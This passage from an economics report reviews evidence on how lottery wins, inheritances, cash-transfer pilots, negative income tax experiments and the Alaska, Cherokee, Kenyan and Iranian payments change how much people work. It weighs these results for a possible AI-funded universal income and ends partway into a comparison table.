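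An older American estimate is lower still. In 2001, Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote reported an MPE of 0.11 for 194 people they had surveyed who won the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, leaving out the biggest prizes. Golosov and colleagues show that differences in measurement account for nearly all of the gap between the two estimates. Their own 0.52 falls to 0.33 if they count prizes before tax, to 0.24 if they also leave out the spouse's earnings, and to 0.13 if they use the Massachusetts study's interest rate of 10%. At that rate, $100,000 is worth about $9,400 a year to a 45-year-old instead of $4,140, so the same loss of earnings is less than half as large relative to the prize's yearly value. Real interest rates in the period Golosov and colleagues studied were nowhere near 10%, and winners can't spend what they pay in tax. Their estimate of 0.52 is therefore the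 better guide to how Americans respond to money they can use.

Dutch lottery winners earned less after winning but were no less likely to have a job. In *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, Picchio, Suetens and van Ours (2015) used records of State Lottery subscribers from 2005 to 2008. They found that a €100,000 prize lowered yearly earnings by about €1,100 after one year and almost €1,800 after three. Young single people without children accounted for most of the change.

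Dutch law probably explains why so few winners quit. Since 2000, employees have been able to change their hours in their current job unless this conflicts with the employer's business interests. In 2013, about a quarter of employed men and three quarters of employed women worked part-time. A Dutch winner who wants to work less can usually do so without quitting, as recipients in the German basic income trial apparently could.

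### Lottery players and heirs

Some people may play the lottery because they hope to quit their jobs. In US tax data, winners had fairly typical earnings and employment before they won. Two years before the win, they earned an average of $34,500 in wages, compared with $33,000 for all working-age tax filers, and 79% of them had a job, compared with 80%. They were less likely to be women (39% against 51%) or married (45% against 58%).

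The largest of the Swedish lotteries by number of winners was a type of savings account that entered holders in prize draws instead of paying interest. About half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s, so its winners were not a group of keen gamblers. Cesarini and colleagues found similar responses in all three lotteries.

A Swiss study offers another check because it includes people who received money without buying a lottery ticket. In *Inheritance and Labor Supply*, Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues (2026) used tax records from the canton of Bern to follow 135,150 people who inherited and 5,340 who won a lottery between 2002 and 2019. Each received at least 10,000 francs, and the average in both groups was a little over 120,000 francs, roughly three years' earnings. The researchers compared people who received different amounts at the same age and in the same year. This also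 reduces the risk of confusing the effect of the money with that of grief, since heirs have usually lost someone whether they inherit a lot or a little.

Both groups earned less afterwards. A 10% larger inheritance lowered earnings by about 0.5%, and a 10% larger lottery win lowered them by about 0.8%. For average earnings and amounts, that is a loss of about 1.60 francs a year for each 100 francs inherited and 2.90 francs for each 100 won. The lottery figure is fairly close to the American $2.30, but with so few winners the true value could be anywhere from less than 1 franc to about 5.

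Brülhart and colleagues think heirs respond less than lottery winners because many of them expected the money and had already adjusted. Earnings did not change in the three years before an inheritance, which suggests that heirs could not predict exactly when it would arrive. They could still have chosen an easier career at 25 because they expected to inherit at 55. Heirs who also played lotteries responded no differently from other heirs, which is evidence against the other obvious explanation, that lottery players care more about free time. The gap between heirs and winners is statistically significant among people aged 55 to 64, but not across all ages.

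Anticipation would matter a great deal for a permanent AI-funded income. Someone who grows up expecting a yearly payment is more like an heir than a lottery winner, and researchers who compared earnings before and after the first check would miss any choices made in advance. In a model fitted to the Swiss data, the lifetime loss of earnings is up to 31% of an inheritance, compared with an estimated 15% of a lottery prize. (Both percentages use the value the money would reach by age 90 at 3% interest, so they are not comparable with the American 0.52.)

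The Swiss response was strongest among people who received the money between ages 55 and 64. From age 60 onward, all of it came from early retirement. Similarly, among American winners aged 62 to 64, an extra $100,000 raised the share who left the labor force by about 5 percentage points.

Brülhart and colleagues estimate that inheritances reduce the total amount of work in the economy by 0.5% to 1.9%, a small effect given that inheritances equal 10% to 15% of national income in rich countries. But much of that money goes to people who have retired or are about to. A yearly payment to every adult would reach many more people with decades of work ahead of them, which is a reason to be careful about applying the inheritance estimate to it.

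### Why pilot participants spent the money as it came

Lottery winners behave roughly as Milton Friedman's permanent income hypothesis predicts. Friedman proposed in the 1950s that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, so they save most of a windfall or temporary payment.

In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) corrected the spending figures from OpenResearch's trial for underreporting. They estimate that recipients spent 38 to 50 cents of each dollar on goods and services they used up quickly and 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods, and used almost nothing to pay down debt. This spending and the 28 cents of other income that households gave up account for 84 cents to $1.02 of each dollar.

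Liquidity constraints are one likely cause. A 27-year-old who expects to earn more at 35 might like to spend some of that future pay now, but few banks will lend against it. It makes sense for that person to spend an extra $1,000 a month as it arrives, even if the payments will stop. Some of the spending was also a kind of saving, since a car bought during the trial remains useful after the trial ends.

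But a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation. In *Five Facts about MPCs*, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel gave people one-off transfers in a randomized experiment and found that they spent 23% of the money within a month. The rate was high even among people with plenty of readily available savings. It rose to 61% when the money came on a card whose balance expired after three weeks, although recipients could have used the card for their usual groceries and saved their own money. People evidently treat money differently depending on how it arrives. They may think of a monthly deposit as pay and a six-figure prize as wealth, though neither the pilot nor the lottery studies tested this.

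How quickly people use the money also determines whether the pilot's MPE is comparable with the lottery MPE. If OpenResearch's recipients had used only the extra $95 a month that the theory predicts, the same fall in their income would imply an MPE of about 1.6. That would mean they gave up $1.60 of income for every extra dollar they used, which is hard to believe. The 0.16 that Vivalt and colleagues report is much more plausible.

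The pilot's estimate of 0.16 covers only the participant, while the lottery estimate of 0.52 covers the household and averages over rich and poor. The pilot's household MPE was 0.28, close to the 0.31 for lottery winners in the bottom income quarter. Most of the apparent conflict between the two estimates therefore disappears when both cover low-income households. The match is this close partly by luck, since pilot participants were younger than the average winner and their payments were temporary.

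### From $12,000 to $60,000 a year

The table shows how much yearly earnings would fall under each of these MPEs if every extra dollar had the same effect.

| Yearly payment | MPE of 0.16 (pilot, individual) | MPE of 0.28 (pilot, household) | MPE of 0.5 (lottery, household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $1,920 | $3,360 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | $9,600 | $16,800 | $30,000 |

The first row extrapolates modestly from the evidence. American lottery winners gained an average of about $7,500 a year, and OpenResearch's recipients got $11,400 more than the control group. The second row is much more speculative. The average American winner earned about $34,500 in wages before winning, so a fall of $30,000 would mean giving up nearly all paid work. Someone who earned $25,000 could not lose that much even by quitting.

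Because earnings can't fall below zero, the effect of each extra dollar must eventually shrink, and it does in the American data. Households that won more than $1 million cut their yearly earnings by less than $1 for each $100 won. A 45-year-old would need a prize of about $1.45 million to fund $60,000 a year for life. At that rate, yearly earnings would fall by less than $14,500, about half of what the straight line predicts. The true drop for a prize of that size could be somewhat larger, because the households that won more than $1 million include some that won far more and had no earnings left to lose.

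The smaller prizes are harder to interpret. Households that won between $30,000 and $300,000 earned over $5.50 less per year for each $100 won. For a 45-year-old, $100 spread over the rest of their life is worth $4.14 a year, so these households apparently gave up more in earnings than they gained in income. Many of them may have spent the money within a few years, perhaps on a long break from work. Their yearly unearned income would then have been higher than the formula gives, and their true MPE lower. Or something about winning, other than the amount, may lead people to work less. An MPE of 0.5 is therefore an average over very different prizes, and it may be too high even for a permanent $12,000.

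The response might also jump somewhere between the two rows. A single person would struggle to live on $12,000 a year in most American cities, so most recipients would still need a job, and many jobs don't offer shorter hours. At $60,000, nearly everyone could realistically quit. Cesarini and colleagues looked for a change in the response at a prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, and found no clear sign of one, but that amount would pay for only a few years without work.

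## How benefit withdrawal and taxes on earnings change work

Lottery winners keep their prize, and recipients in the OpenResearch trial kept their $1,000 a month, regardless of how much they earned. Many government programs instead pay less as earnings rise. If wage taxes fund a universal payment, they take a share of every paycheck. Both arrangements reduce what people gain from an extra hour of work, which adds a substitution effect to the income effect.

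### Three designs for one household

Suppose a household gets $12,000 a year if it earns nothing. One way to deliver the money is a negative income tax, in which the government guarantees a minimum income and withdraws part of the benefit as earnings rise. *The negative income tax* (1981) gives the formula:

B = G − tY

Here B is the benefit, G is the guarantee, Y is the family's other income and t is the share of each extra dollar of Y that the program takes back. If G is $12,000 and t is 50%, the benefit reaches zero when Y reaches $24,000.

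A UBI would pay the $12,000 at every level of earnings. If households earn $50,000 on average, a 24% tax on all wages would cover the cost, as long as nobody changed how much they worked. If the money came from another source, such as AI profits, the UBI would not require a new tax on wages. The table shows how much the household could spend under each design, excluding existing taxes and any taxes that pay for the negative income tax.

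| Household earnings | Negative income tax, 50% withdrawal | UBI with a 24% wage tax | UBI with no wage tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $17,000 | $19,600 | $22,000 |
| $20,000 | $22,000 | $27,200 | $32,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $62,000 |
| Gain from earning $20,000 instead of $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,600 | $10,000 |

The UBI with no wage tax doesn't reduce what a household gains by working more, but it has the largest income effect, because a household earning $20,000 is $12,000 richer than it would be without the program. The negative income tax makes the same household only $2,000 richer and halves what it gains by earning a little more. Which program would reduce the household's work more depends on how strongly people respond to having extra money and to keeping less of what they earn.

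At $50,000 in earnings, the household pays $12,000 in wage tax and gets $12,000 back. It is no richer, but it keeps only $7,600 of the next $10,000 it earns, so any cut in its work is a substitution effect.

### The American experiments

The US government tested negative income taxes in four experiments between 1968 and 1982, with about 8,700 families, including the control groups. In *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, Munnell (1986) introduces conference papers on the results, including a survey by the economist Gary Burtless of how much less people worked. The table gives guarantees as a percentage of the poverty line and changes in yearly hours worked relative to the control group.

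| Experiment | Families | Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours | Single mothers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1,357 | 50–125% | 30–70% | −1.2% | −24.6% | – |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 809 | 50–100% | 30–70% | −2.8% | −27.9% | – |
| Gary, Indiana | 1,780 | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% | −6.5% | +5.0% | −30.0% |
| Seattle and Denver | 4,800 | 92–135% | 50–80% | −8.8% | −17.9% | −14.0% |
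| Average, weighted by sample size | | | | −7.0% | −17.0% | −17.0% |

The Seattle–Denver experiment was the largest and most generous, and nearly all of its estimates are statistically significant, while those from the other experiments often are not. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) reports that a family of four in Seattle or Denver with no other income received $17,600, $22,200 or $25,900 a year in 2013 dollars. Some families faced a constant withdrawal rate of 50% or 70%. For others the rate began at 70% or 80% and fell as they earned more.

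Husbands in Seattle and Denver worked 164 fewer hours a year, or about four full-time weeks. Wives worked 128 fewer hours and single mothers 144 fewer. The percentage drop was larger for wives than for husbands because wives had been working only about 715 hours a year, compared with 1,860 for husbands. Most of the drop came from longer periods without a job, as in the OpenResearch trial, and little from shorter working weeks.

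Couples in Seattle and Denver received $2,700 a year more in transfers than couples in the control group (in 1985 dollars) and reported earning almost $1,800 less. Burtless calculated that the payments raised their incomes by only $900. Couples reported earning 67 cents less for each extra dollar they received, compared with 28 cents for households in the OpenResearch trial. The program replaced about half of the lost earnings, and this 50% withdrawal rate probably explains part of the gap, as does a problem with the data.

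### Misreported earnings and uneven groups

A family on a negative income tax gets a bigger payment if it reports lower earnings, which gives it a reason to hide income that families in the control group didn't have. When researchers checked the interviews against employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system, the entire fall in earnings in Gary disappeared, along with much of the fall in employment. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared, while the falls for husbands and single mothers had probably been only slightly overstated.

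Price and Song find that correcting for misreporting reduces the average loss of earnings in Seattle and Denver from $1,600 to $1,000 per adult per year, in 2013 dollars. The correction also increases the gain in family income after tax from $640 to $2,000. The program therefore raised families' incomes much more than Burtless's calculation suggests.

Burtless argued that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost earnings. Another economist at the conference, Orley Ashenfelter, replied that a national program could check incomes against government records, so hidden earnings would cost little. An unconditional payment avoids the problem because reporting lower earnings doesn't increase it.

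In some places, the treatment and control groups also differed before the experiment began. Adults in Seattle's treatment group earned $1,400 a year less than those in the control group, a gap unlikely to arise by chance when average earnings are about $15,000. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2024) concludes that randomization failed in both Seattle and Gary. It also finds that single mothers in Denver, and in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, worked more under a negative income tax.

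Existing welfare rules may help explain that result. Single mothers could already get welfare, and under the official rules their benefits sometimes fell by nearly a dollar for each extra dollar they earned. A negative income tax with 50% withdrawal would have let a mother who actually lost that much keep more of her earnings. But welfare offices often reduced benefits by less than the rules allowed, so it is hard to know how many mothers faced such high rates.

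### Separating the income from the tax

The experiments assigned families different guarantees and withdrawal rates, which should have let economists separate the income effect from the substitution effect. But to save money, the organizers put more of the better-off families on the generous plans. Comparing plans directly would mix the effect of the plan with differences between the families, so economists used statistical models instead.

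Burtless averaged the estimates from these models. If take-home pay per hour falls by 10%, and the family gets enough money to be no worse off, husbands' hours fall by about 0.9%, wives' by 1.8% and single mothers' by 1.4%. If income rises by 10% with no change in pay per hour, hours fall by about 1.1% for husbands and wives and 1.8% for single mothers.

These responses look similar in size, but a 50% withdrawal rate is a very large cut in take-home pay from extra work. Most control families who were not on benefits lost between 20 and 35 cents of each extra dollar to taxes. A husband who went from losing 25 cents to losing 50 would keep a third less of each extra dollar. These estimates imply that he would work 3% fewer hours even if his family were no richer. His family's income would have to rise by 26% to reduce his hours by the same amount.

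Ashenfelter feared that the models mainly reflected what the researchers already believed. The raw evidence gives some support to that view. Price and Song report that families with larger guarantees generally cut back more on work, but different withdrawal rates did not lead to clearly different responses.

The time limit makes it even harder to separate the income effect from the substitution effect. It weakens the income effect, as in any short trial. Burtless compares the experiments to a sale on leisure, because families knew that time off would cost them more in lost income once the experiment ended. This should make the measured substitution effect larger than it would be under a permanent program.

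About a quarter of the families in Seattle and Denver were on five-year plans. At the peak, husbands on these plans worked 13% fewer hours, wives 27% fewer and single mothers 32% fewer. The reduction for husbands was about twice that of husbands on three-year plans in their second year, which suggests that short trials of generous plans understate the effect of a permanent program. Researchers also estimated that husbands took 2.4 years to reach 90% of their full response, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5 years. If people respond as slowly today, a three-year pilot would end before many recipients had finished adjusting.

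Price and Song used Social Security records to follow some of the Seattle and Denver families for four decades. Adults on the three-year plans earned about as much as the control group just after the payments stopped. But over the following decades, adults who had received payments earned $1,800 a year less on average, mostly because of lower earnings between ages 50 and 60. Their children's earnings did not change significantly.

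The effect adds up to about $3 of lost lifetime earnings for each dollar of transfers. Some parents may have saved part of the money and retired earlier, but savings can hardly explain all of it. Lost work experience or a lasting preference for free time might also have contributed. The imbalance in Seattle is another reason for caution, although the estimates for Denver alone are similar but less precise.

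### Finland raises the reward for work

Finland ran an experiment that gave unemployed people almost no extra money while they were out of work, but let them keep much more if they found a job. This is close to the opposite of a negative income tax experiment.

For two years from January 2017, the Finnish government paid €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58, chosen at random from those on minimum unemployment benefits. Participation was mandatory. The payment replaced a benefit worth about the same after tax, but recipients did not have to look for work to get the new payment. The government had also wanted to include people with jobs, but the tax authority said it could not make the necessary changes in time.

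Normally, unemployed Finns lose 50 cents of their benefit for each euro they earn above €300 a month, and many lose housing benefits too. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated the participation tax rate, which is the share of a new job's wage that someone loses to taxes and reduced benefits. For a job paying €2,000 a month, the trial cut the average rate from 65.5% to 42.5%. Taking the job therefore added €1,150 a month to a recipient's income instead of €690.

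Raising the gain from taking a typical low-paid job by two-thirds had little effect on employment in the first year. People in the control group worked an average of 49 days in 2017, and recipients worked 1.5 days more, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. Even the top of that range is only an 11% increase.

In 2018 the difference was larger. Recipients worked 6.6 more days than the control group, which worked 77, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 11.9 days. They also earned about €295 more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

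However, on January 1 the government had introduced an "activation model" that cut people's unemployment benefits by 4.65% for three months unless they had worked at least 18 hours or spent five days in an employment program during the previous three months. The basic income itself was exempt, so the change put more pressure on the control group.

The trial's true effect in 2018 was larger than 6.6 days if the new rule pushed people in the control group into jobs, and smaller if it pushed them into training courses instead. Verho and colleagues therefore treat the 2018 result as a combined effect of the basic income and the reform. Hämäläinen and Verho argue in a 2020 blog post, *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, that separating the two hardly matters for policy, because the effect was too small in either year to make basic income a good way to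 raise employment.

The people in the trial had more trouble finding jobs than most. About a third had only a basic education, a quarter spoke a foreign language at home, and long-term unemployment was common. The trial raised the financial reward for working most in jobs paying at least €1,700 a month, which many of them may not have been able to get. VATT, the research institute where two of the evaluators worked, concluded that for some recipients, neither bureaucracy nor financial incentives were the main obstacle to finding work.

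Dropping the job-search requirement appeared to do little harm. In 2017 recipients spent about 97 days in employment programs, compared with 110 in the control group. Some had a financial reason to keep participating, because the programs paid a supplement and parents had to stay registered as jobseekers to get extra money for their children. The trial left out people with steady jobs, so it could not test whether a basic income would lead them to quit.

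### Models of a UBI paid for by taxes

No experiment has made a whole country pay for its own UBI, so economists use models to predict the effects. Burtless used the Seattle–Denver results to simulate a national negative income tax. He estimated that lower earnings would offset 40% to 58% of the extra transfers to two-parent families, but only 16% to 20% of those to single mothers.

His simulations also showed a tradeoff in setting the withdrawal rate. Lowering it encourages existing recipients to work, but it also extends payments to better-off households, who then have less reason to work. In the $12,000 example, cutting the rate from 50% to 30% would raise the income at which payments stop from $24,000 to $40,000. A lower rate also costs more: Burtless estimated that a guarantee at the poverty line would cost about $60 billion a year more than existing welfare and food stamps if the withdrawal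 rate were moderate, and about $20 billion more if it were higher.

In the 2021 version of their lottery study, Golosov and colleagues consider a UBI funded by an additional tax on all earnings. They estimate that each dollar of UBI would reduce earnings by at least 52 cents, the marginal propensity to earn (MPE) they found among lottery winners. For this lower bound, they count only the effect of receiving the payment and assume that the new tax does not lead people to earn more.

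For a UBI of $12,000 per household, the bound implies a loss of more than $6,000 from average earnings of about $50,000. Lower earnings also reduce revenue from existing taxes by about 11 cents per dollar of UBI, so the government would need to raise about $13,300 per household instead of $12,000. That requires a tax of roughly 27% instead of 24%.

The tax's effect on earnings depends on the uncompensated elasticity, which is the percentage by which earnings fall when workers keep 1% less of each dollar they earn. If the elasticity is 0.3, earnings fall by about a dollar for each dollar of UBI, with 52 cents due to the payment and 48 cents due to the tax. If it is zero, earnings fall by only the 52 cents.

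An elasticity of zero means that the tax's income and substitution effects cancel out, not that people ignore the tax. Average estimates from the American experiments are close to zero for husbands and single mothers and slightly positive for wives. In Norway, Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) put the elasticity at 0.0 for people with middle incomes and about 0.3 for those with high incomes.

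If those estimates are right, funding a UBI without taxing wages would prevent less of the drop in earnings than people might expect. Middle-income workers would reduce their earnings by about as much as under a wage tax, because they would keep the payment without being taxed for it. The main difference would be among high earners. This assumes that the lottery MPE applies to a payment that reaches everyone.

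People who share earnings may also care how much others work. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (Weston, 2026) models workers who keep part of their wages and split the rest equally. More sharing leads them to work less if they think others will respond only weakly to their choices, but more if they expect a strong response, because their extra effort would then also increase what they get from everyone else. The paper does not estimate which case is closer to the truth.

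A permanent tax could also affect how much people save and what they learn. *Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) models families over several generations, with parents who invest in their children's skills and workers who may lose their jobs. In the model, a UBI leaves people much worse off overall. In the paper's 2020 version, older people gain, while younger people and future generations lose.

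Weston attributes the losses for future generations to the extra taxes, which leave people with less education, fewer skills and less capital. If workers keep less of what they earn, a degree is worth less to them, and parents have less reason to pay for one. The UBI provides a safety net for people who lose their jobs, including to automation, but in the model this doesn't make up for the losses.

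Daruich and Fernández compared their model with versions that left out parents' investment in children or changes in the capital market, and found that parental investment accounted for most of the harm. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the tax from the effect of the payment. A UBI that needed no new tax on wages would not reduce the return on education in this way. But the losses remained under several ways of financing the UBI, so replacing one tax with another may not avoid them.

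## What happens when a whole population receives a lasting dividend

The 1,000 people who received OpenResearch's payments lived among millions of others in and around Dallas and Chicago. If they ate out more often, no restaurant had to hire another cook, and if they cut their hours, employers could find someone else at the same wage. They also knew the payments would stop after three years. If a whole population received a lasting dividend, shops would have more customers, employers might have to pay more to keep staff, and people could plan their careers around money they expected to receive for life.

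### From payment to hiring

Suppose every resident of a region gets $1,000 from a source outside it. People save part of the money and spend another part on goods from elsewhere. The rest becomes income for local businesses and their workers, who then spend some of it locally too. If people spend a fraction m of each extra dollar on local output, the extra local output per dollar of transfer is:

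m + m² + m³ + … = m / (1 − m)

This is the simplest version of what economists call a transfer multiplier. Each dollar adds a little over 50 cents of local output if m is 0.35, and about $3.20 if m is 0.76.

Higher sales don't always lead to more jobs. A shop with idle staff can serve more customers without hiring anyone. A busy shop can hire, offer higher pay to attract workers, or raise its prices, in which case the dividend buys less. Any hiring also counteracts the income effect, so total employment could stay the same even when both occur.

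### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska earned about $900 million when oil companies began developing its North Slope, and state legislators quickly spent it. Voters responded by creating the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save and invest part of the state's mineral royalties. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023) reports that dividends were not part of the original plan. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to give residents a reason to protect the fund, and the state paid the first dividend, $1,000, in 1982. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for at least a year qualifies, including children.

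The fund now holds stocks, bonds, real estate and other assets from around the world. For most of its history, a formula based on the fund's average income over five years set the dividend, so the amount depended little on Alaska's own economy. It still varied a great deal, from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. (In 2008 each resident got $3,269, but $1,200 of that was a one-time energy rebate.)

Since 2017 the legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Residents received $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed about $3,900 and the final amount was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief that Sabbatini,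 a reporter at the Juneau Independent, attributes to higher oil revenue during the Iran war.

The 2025 dividend cost a little over $600 million, less than 1% of a fund that Fortune (2025) valued at $83 billion. Paying each resident $12,000 would have cost more than $7 billion, or nearly 9% of the fund. Few funds could pay out that share every year without shrinking.

### Employment in Alaska and a synthetic Alaska

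Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, built a comparison group for Alaska from other states using a method called synthetic control. The estimated effect in year t is:

Effect in year t = (Alaska's rate in year t) − Σ wₛ × (state s's rate in year t)

The weights, wₛ, are non-negative and add up to one. Jones and Marinescu chose them so that the weighted average of the other states matched Alaska's employment, age, sex, education and industry mix from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend. For employment, the states with positive weights included Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise 1,836 times, pretending that the dividend had started in another state or another year.

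From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans aged 16 and over with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic Alaska, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, and the interval excludes zero. That is a large difference, given that about 10% worked part-time before the dividend. Married women seem to account for much of the increase in part-time work.

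Some Alaskans may have moved from full-time to part-time work, or the dividend may have drawn people without jobs into part-time work. When Jones and Marinescu used the same weights for employment and part-time work, employment rose by 3.2 points, while the increase in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The average household received about $3,960 a year in dividends, worth about $119,000 over a lifetime. Based on the Swedish lottery results, Jones and Marinescu calculate that this much extra wealth should have reduced employment by about 1.7 points. They then estimate how much the added spending should have raised it:

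0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 × ($1,495 / $100,000) ≈ 0.010

This assumes that people spend half of their dividend, that 69% of that spending stays in Alaska, and that each $100,000 of local spending supports 1.9 jobs. The average dividend is $1,495 per person in 2010 dollars. The result is a gain of 1.0 point, which would leave a net fall of 0.7 points.

Jones and Marinescu think extra demand probably explains why employment did not fall. Their estimate is too imprecise to show this, because its confidence interval includes the falls of 0.7 and 1.7 points that they would expect without extra demand. The estimate does make a fall of more than 3 points unlikely.

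They also compared industries to look for the effect of demand. When Alaskans have more to spend, a restaurant in Anchorage gains business but a fish processor that sells to Japan does not. If the dividend reduced people's willingness to work and also raised local demand, employment should have fallen more in traded industries than in non-traded ones. They estimate that it fell 4.8 points in traded industries and rose 0.2 points in non-traded ones.

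That is the expected pattern, but in both groups of industries the synthetic Alaska matched the real one poorly before 1982, with a worse fit than in more than 99% of the placebo comparisons. The size of the fall in traded industries is also hard to reconcile with steady total employment, unless industries outside the two groups grew.

Alaska changed in other ways at about the same time. Workers finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline five years before the first dividend, and the state repealed its income tax in 1980. Bibler and colleagues note that the tax had rates of up to 14.5%, so ending it could have encouraged work and hidden a negative effect of the dividend. Jones and Marinescu found no sign that the repeal changed employment, but they had less than two years of data between the repeal and the first payment. When they also matched states on oil production, the dividend's estimated effect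 on employment became more positive.

### Shorter hours after the October check

Alaska pays most dividends in early October, so researchers can look for a short-run response. Bibler and colleagues used monthly surveys from 1994 to 2017 to test whether work changed more after October in years with larger dividends. Alaskan employment is about 15% higher in midsummer than in January, a much bigger swing than in other states, so they could not simply compare Alaska with other states over the same months.

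An extra $1,000 per person reduced employed women's work by 1.25 hours a week over the following months, with larger effects among mothers of young children. The share of women with jobs did not change. Men's hours did not change either, but the share of men with jobs rose by 1.7 percentage points through December. Bibler and colleagues interpret this rise as the most direct evidence so far that a universal payment leads businesses to hire. Overall, they estimate that an extra $1,000 reduces total work by 1.6% in the months after the payment, or 0.8% over the year.

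The hours result is a reason to doubt that the dividend has no effect on work, but it may be a poor guide to the effect of a monthly income. Someone who takes time off in November because a check has just arrived might spread that time over the year if the money came in installments. If people worked a little less in every month because they expected dividends for life, a comparison of autumn with summer would not show the reduction. Each year also has only one dividend amount, so the study in effect compares 24 payments, and a few unusual autumns could affect the result.

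An earlier study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, from 2018, found larger responses. They estimated that a 10% larger dividend reduced work by about 1% among men, single women and married women. But everyone receives the same dividend in a given year, so these estimates come from comparing families of different sizes. A family with three children gets more money than a childless couple, but the parents may also work different hours for reasons unrelated to the dividend.

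### Children who grow up with a dividend

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared its casino profits with all its members since the 1990s. Each adult received about $4,000 a year in the early years. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) uses data on families from a long-running survey of local children that began before the payments did. The paper compares Cherokee children with neighbors whose families received no payments, and younger Cherokee children with older ones who had spent less of their childhood with the extra money.

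The payments had no detectable effect on how much parents worked, though new jobs at the casino may have hidden a small drop. Because only tribe members received the money, the study shows little about wages or prices in the wider area.

In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to children having about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made them 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime by age 16 or 17. Akee and colleagues think better parenting is a likely reason, since parents reported supervising their children more closely and getting along with them better.

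The tribe also gave teenagers a direct reason to stay in school by keeping children's own shares in trust and letting those who graduated from high school collect the money at 18 instead of 21. Both the older and younger children faced this rule, so it can't easily explain the whole difference between them, but the younger ones had more money waiting. An income without this condition might therefore increase schooling by less than this dividend did. A three-year pilot can't test this, because its effects on a nine-year-old's education would not appear until long after the payments ended.

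### Measuring the added demand in Kenya

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in rural Kenya that measured the effects of extra demand directly. The researchers worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that one of them co-founded, to pay about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The money arrived in three installments over eight months and equaled about three quarters of a typical recipient household's yearly spending.

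Egger and colleagues divided a study area of 653 villages into 68 small areas. They made payments in two thirds of the villages in 33 randomly chosen areas, and in one third of the villages in the other 35. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof received the money, which was about a third of all households. Varying the share of villages let the researchers measure how payments in one place affected people and businesses nearby. In the 12 months with the most payments, the money equaled about 16% of the paid villages' economic output.

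Eighteen months after the payments started, recipients were spending about 13% more per year than they otherwise would have, and so were households that received nothing. Wage earnings had risen in the households that received nothing, and they had not run down their savings or received much money from neighbors. Business revenue was up 65% in villages that received payments and 48% in those that did not.

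Recipients did not work less. Their households worked about 1.4 more hours a week than they would have without the money, though that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hourly wages for people who received no money rose by about a quarter, a result of borderline statistical significance.

The researchers estimated the multiplier as the total increase in the area's output divided by the amount transferred. Adding up spending gave 2.6 and adding up income gave 2.5, so each dollar apparently raised local output by about $2.50. These figures are uncertain. In the working paper, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2019) report an average multiplier of 2.4 with a standard error of 1.4.

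Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Businesses seem to have had plenty of spare capacity. The average non-farm business had only 1.9 customers an hour, and most had just one worker. A grain mill owner who spends much of the day waiting can serve twice as many people without buying another machine.

Households spent about 76 cents of each dollar on local output, so the simple formula predicts a multiplier of about 3.2. Under Jones and Marinescu's assumptions, Alaskans spend only about 35 cents of each dollar on local output. Alaskan businesses probably also have less idle time. GiveDirectly notes that prices in richer economies often rise when demand increases this fast.

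### A payment to a whole country

Iran came close to paying everyone. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of energy and bread, which it had long subsidized, and began depositing 455,000 rials per person, then about $45, in family bank accounts each month. More than 70 million people received the money, which initially came to more than a quarter of median household income.

*Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) compared surveys of the same households before and after the payments began. It found no overall fall in hours worked or the share of people working. Some service workers seem to have worked more, perhaps because the cash helped them expand a small business. An earlier version of the paper found signs that young people, many of whom had weak ties to the labor market, worked less.

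Iranians gained less than the full payment because they also had to pay more for fuel and bread. Poor households gained most, since they had used less of the subsidized energy. For a family that drove a lot, the higher prices might have nearly canceled out the payment. The income effect should therefore have been smaller than the payments alone suggest.

The payment also lost value quickly because the government kept the amount fixed in rials while inflation rose, passing 30% a year by 2013. International sanctions, a fall in the currency and the higher energy prices all contributed to that inflation, so Iran's experience does not show how much a universal payment alone would raise prices.

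### From one region to a whole economy

The table compares the four programs on the features that matter most for an AI-funded income.

| Program | Duration | Approximate size | Recipients | Source of funds |
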